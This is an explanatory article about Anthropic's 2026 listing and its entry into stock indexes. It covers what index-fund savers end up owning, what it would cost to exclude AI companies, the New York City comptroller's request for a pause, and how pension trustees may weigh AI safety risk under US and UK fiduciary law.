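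Funds and other products worth more than $800 billion track the Nasdaq-100, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Enter Nasdaq-100 Alongside December Reconstitution* (2026). When SpaceX joined the index, one estimate put the forced buying of its shares at $22 billion to $27 billion. Angel, a commentator quoted by Global Finance, thought Nasdaq had changed its rules to attract listings to its exchange, whereas other index providers had no such incentive.

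Index funds buy from existing shareholders, so none of the money goes to the developer. Insiders who want to sell gain most from the extra demand, although it doesn't guarantee them a higher price. SpaceX's shares, for example, fell nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq-100.

### What a $50,000 retirement account owns

Vanguard estimated that Anthropic would start at 0.05% to 0.15% of its total-market fund. A saver with $50,000 in the fund would own $25 to $75 of Anthropic. The amount is small because index providers count only the shares the public can buy, which Vanguard expected to be worth $50 billion to $105 billion. The shares sold in the offering were worth about $110 billion at the first day's close, so $75 is a better estimate than $25.

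The saver's holding will grow as insiders sell their shares. Vanguard's upper estimate implies the whole US market is worth about $70 trillion. If all of Anthropic's shares counted toward the index, at the roughly $1.3 trillion they were worth after the first day of trading, the saver would own a little over $900 of the company. The actual figure will stay lower as long as the founders, Alphabet and Amazon keep their stakes.

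Savers who combine an S&P 500 fund with an "extended market" fund, which holds most other US companies, can check the second fund for Anthropic shares. Vanguard expected Anthropic to make up 0.65% to 1.30% of its extended market fund, or $325 to $650 of a $50,000 holding.

Most savers have far more money in AI through large technology companies. The table uses the index weights in Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100* (2026).

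| Company | Share of the Nasdaq-100 | Amount in a $50,000 fund |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 9.38% | $4,690 |
| Alphabet | 9.19% | $4,595 |
| Microsoft | 8.95% | $4,475 |
| Amazon | 7.22% | $3,610 |
| Meta | 4.14% | $2,070 |
| **These five together** | **38.88%** | **$19,440** |
| SpaceX | 4.86% | $2,430 |

This saver already owns about $365 of Anthropic indirectly, because Anthropic makes up roughly 4% of Alphabet's value and 5% of Amazon's. A total-market fund is less concentrated. If the five companies made up 20% of it, a $50,000 account would have $10,000 in them, including about $190 indirectly in Anthropic.

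Moving to an S&P 500 fund to avoid Anthropic therefore makes little sense. The saver avoids a direct holding of about $75, but if S&P 500 companies make up 85% of the market's value, the amount they have invested in the five giants rises from $10,000 to about $11,800.

### What would it cost to leave them out?

Excluding companies makes a fund's returns differ from those of its index. The usual measure is tracking error, the typical size of the difference over a year. If the fund spreads the money across the remaining stocks in proportion, then:

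**Tracking error = share of the index excluded × volatility of the gap between the excluded and remaining stocks' returns**

The volatilities in this table are assumptions.

| Exclusion | Share of the index | Volatility of the gap | Tracking error | Typical yearly difference on $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from a total-market fund | 0.15% | 50% | 0.08% | $38 |
| Meta and SpaceX, from a Nasdaq-100 fund | 9.0% | 25% | 2.3% | $1,125 |
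| The five large companies, from a Nasdaq-100 fund | 38.9% | 15% | 5.8% | $2,900 |

The difference can be a gain or a loss. If the five excluded companies return no more than the others on average, the saver only takes on extra risk. If they return two percentage points a year more, excluding them costs the saver about $390 in the first year.

The California pension system CalPERS stopped investing in tobacco in 2001. Its consultant, Wilshire Associates, later estimated that this had cost more than $3 billion in missed gains, or about 1% of the fund's assets in 2016. The board voted that year to keep the ban anyway. But tobacco is only a small part of the market. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended new ethical exclusions by the country's sovereign wealth fund, after the government warned that the rules could force the fund to sell large US technology companies. The ethical concern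 was those companies' services to Israel, but a broad AI exclusion could force the same sales.

Few ready-made funds suit savers with an AI safety objection. The Defiance Large Cap ex-Mag 7 ETF, launched in 2024, leaves out all five giants along with Apple and Tesla, but its name is no guarantee that it will avoid Anthropic or SpaceX. The ProShares S&P 500 Ex-Technology ETF keeps Alphabet, Meta and Amazon because S&P classifies them as communications or consumer companies. Many funds sold as sustainable own more technology than an ordinary index fund does, because they drop oil companies and put that money into other sectors.

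An equal-weight fund of 500 companies puts about 0.2% into each, so the five giants would make up roughly $500 of a $50,000 account. The fund excludes no companies, but it moves the saver's money towards smaller ones. People with individual retirement accounts can usually buy any of these funds. Members of a workplace plan can choose only from the funds it offers, unless the plan lets them trade through a brokerage account.

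### The New York comptroller's letter

Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, oversees pension funds that provide for more than 750,000 people and held $330 billion at the end of August 2026. In mid-October he wrote to Amodei asking Anthropic to pause its offering until it had dealt with the safety, governance and pace problems it had itself described.

Levine relied heavily on the company's own words, citing Amodei's September call for a slowdown and the prospectus's warning of existential risk, according to Boursorama's *Risques de l'IA* (2026). He wanted the prudence that Amodei had urged about the pace of frontier AI development to apply to the timing of the IPO as well. He also argued that a catastrophic safety failure after the listing could sharply lower the share price, as reported in 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026).

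CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO* reported that the city's funds had only about $7 million in Anthropic, through private equity. That is 0.002% of their assets. But the city also tracks the Russell 3000, a broad index of US companies, and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns* quoted a spokesperson as saying that the funds would "automatically become long-term investors" once Anthropic joined it. At Vanguard's upper estimate, every $10 billion invested in such an index would include $15 million of Anthropic, about twice the city's existing stake.

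Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the letter. By 16 October it had opened a line of communication with Levine, according to a post on X relayed by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026). On 15 October the company announced that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would get the same level of access as Anthropic employees. Anthropic had promised this in September, so Levine deserves little credit for it.

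He repeated his warnings in early November, according to Al Bayan's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»*. The listing went ahead on 19 November.

The letter had little force because Levine's office had already said that the funds would buy the shares automatically. He could have strengthened it by asking the pension boards to exclude Anthropic from the index unless it met stated conditions. He couldn't have ordered this himself, because the comptroller's staff make recommendations and each of the city's five funds has a board that must approve investment decisions (Jewish Telegraphic Agency, *Can Zohran Mamdani divest NYC from Israel?*, 2025).

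Even a successful request might not have slowed Anthropic's research, because the company had enough cash to continue it through a delay of several months. The delay would mainly have given investors more time to negotiate while the company still wanted their money.

### What does the law let trustees weigh?

Trustees have a fiduciary duty to manage the money for the members' benefit, not to promote their own views. A trustee can therefore more easily defend excluding a developer because its shares are too risky than because its work is wrong.

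A 1974 law called ERISA covers most private employers' pension plans in the United States and requires trustees to act prudently and solely in the interest of members. The Supreme Court held in *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014) that the benefits trustees must pursue are financial. Trustees may consider whether an AI accident, a lawsuit or a government ban would damage an investment, but they may not accept a lower return to slow the AI race.

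A 2022 Labor Department rule allows trustees to consider environmental and social factors that affect risk and return. It also lets them choose on other grounds when two investments serve members equally well. The department said in 2025 that it would replace the rule. Trustees who record their financial reasoning will be safer under either version, because the statute's duties take precedence over any department rule.

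Courts may also look at trustees' motives. In 2025 a federal judge in Texas ruled that American Airlines had breached its duty of loyalty by letting its fund manager's environmental aims influence its retirement plan. But the judge also found that the airline had followed a prudent process, and awarded no damages. Trustees who follow normal industry practice can still lose such a case if they seem to have had a purpose other than serving the plan's members.

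ERISA doesn't cover city and state pension funds, so Levine's boards follow New York law. Three of them had earlier agreed to sell their holdings in fossil fuel companies, and some city workers sued. A New York court dismissed the case in 2024 because the workers would receive the same guaranteed pensions whatever the funds earned, so they hadn't suffered any loss. That gives the boards some protection from lawsuits by their members, though taxpayers have to cover any shortfall.

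British law allows more room for moral objections. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, set out a two-part test in 2014, and the Supreme Court endorsed it in 2020. Trustees may act on a non-financial concern if:

- they have good reason to think that members share it, and
- the decision doesn't risk significant financial harm to the fund.

Leaving out Anthropic, at 0.15% of an index, would easily pass the second part, but leaving out five companies that make up a fifth of the index probably wouldn't, unless the trustees could find good substitutes.

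The first condition, that members agree, is harder to satisfy for AI. The Law Commission thought trustees could sometimes assume agreement, for example about weapons that an international treaty bans. It suggested that they should probably keep to financial factors on controversial subjects. Many members use AI at work and may admire the companies that make it, so trustees would need to survey them. The survey should ask about the specific exclusion, because many people who want to keep the shares would also say yes to "Do you worry about AI?"

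UK charities have more freedom. In 2022 the High Court allowed two charities to adopt an investment policy based on the Paris climate agreement, after their trustees weighed the possible financial cost against the charities' purposes. A university endowment or a religious charity could use similar reasoning about AI if it could connect the danger from AI to its purposes.

### Does a diversified fund have its own reason to want caution?

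A universal owner is an investor so diversified that when one company harms the rest of the economy, the investor loses money on its other holdings. James Hawley and Andrew Williams developed the idea in *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000), and the chapter *Financing Our Final Hour* extends the discussion to catastrophic risk. The idea is attractive to trustees because it turns a worry about society into a financial concern, which the law lets them consider.

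Suppose moving faster would make a developer worth $100 billion more, but would add one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that halves the value of the rest of the $70 trillion US market. The expected loss to other companies is about $350 billion. A fund that owns 0.1% of everything would gain $100 million from the developer and lose an expected $350 million elsewhere. A founder who owned 1.8% of the developer and nothing else would gain $1.8 billion. The fund's investors would therefore have a financial reason to want the developer to slow down, even though its founder would want to go faster.

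But diversified funds also share in the benefits of AI. If moving faster made other companies 0.5% more valuable, for instance by lowering their costs, the gain would cancel the $350 billion loss and leave the fund $100 million better off. Many funds have already profited from Anthropic itself. Its listing brought gains to pension funds for teachers and firefighters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s record IPO nets huge windfall for L.A. investors* (2026). Universal ownership gives trustees a reason to count the damage to other companies, but they still have to judge whether the damage outweighs the benefits.

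Counting only financial losses also badly understates the risk of extinction, because a portfolio can't lose more than all its value. A 1% chance that everyone dies costs a $50,000 account $500 in expected value. US agencies value a life at more than $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, a 1% risk to the saver's own life would count as a loss of more than $100,000. A trustee who is allowed to consider only the pension's value would ignore nearly all the harm.

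Selling the developer's shares doesn't protect a diversified fund, since an AI disaster would still damage everything else it owns. Voting won't achieve much at Anthropic, where the founders can outvote everyone else. The fund has a better reason to support laws that bind every developer, because a rule for one company might move business to its rivals.

The fund pays for its own lobbying and receives only a small part of the benefit, but lobbying can still be worth the money. In the example, preventing the speed-up would save the fund $250 million after subtracting the gain it would lose on the developer. Spending $1 million on a campaign would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by more than 0.4 percentage points. A saver with $50,000 has too little at stake to justify that spending alone, which is a good reason to ask a pension fund to do it.

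### What would an exclusion rule say?

Large public investors have drawn opposite conclusions from Anthropic's talk of danger. Levine treated it as a reason to ask for a delay, but he didn't ask for his funds to exclude the company. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, has invested more than $4.5 billion and plans to stay invested. Chong reports in *‘IPO and beyond’* that a GIC managing director said Anthropic's emphasis on responsible development had strengthened the fund's confidence. GIC's stake was worth about $15 billion at the offer price, so the fund also had a large financial reason to be satisfied.

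The usual criteria for excluding companies would not suit an investor that wanted to exclude an AI developer on safety grounds. When the Dutch pension fund ABP decided in 2018 to sell its holdings in tobacco and nuclear weapons companies, it applied four tests.

| ABP's test | Tobacco and nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| The product harms people by its nature | Yes, in ABP's view | No; most uses are harmless or helpful |
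| Shareholders can't change this | Yes | Largely true where founders control the votes |
| The world would lose nothing without the product | Yes, in ABP's view | No |
| A worldwide treaty aims to eliminate it | Yes | No |

Investment rules on tobacco often exclude companies that earn more than a set share of their revenue from it. A similar rule for AI would exclude Anthropic but might not exclude Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising. The rule would then treat the two developers differently, even though funding a model with advertising revenue instead of investors' money doesn't make it safer.

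Rules on nuclear weapons deal with this better, because they often cover any company that makes a key component. Norway's fund excluded Airbus for its part in French nuclear missiles, although Airbus mainly makes civil aircraft. The same principle applied to AI would cover Alphabet and Microsoft, and arguably Nvidia, whose chips many developers use. A fund that adopted it would have the tracking error of a very broad exclusion.

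Norway's rules also allow exclusion for conduct, when there is an unacceptable risk that a company contributes to serious wrongdoing. This approach suits AI best because it can distinguish between developers. A fund could exclude any company that the Future of Life Institute gives an F for existential safety. Under the institute's 2026 grades, that would remove Meta and SpaceX, which together make up 9% of the Nasdaq-100, and keep Anthropic and Alphabet. The fund could readmit either excluded company if it published a credible safety plan.

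Trustees who think that racing to build superintelligence is wrong in itself would find this rule too lenient, since even the best grade for existential safety was a D+. They could require at least a C, but this would exclude every leading developer and bring back the cost of excluding Alphabet. As a compromise, they could set the pass mark at D now and announce that it will rise to C in three years, which would give the companies time to improve and the fund time to find substitutes.
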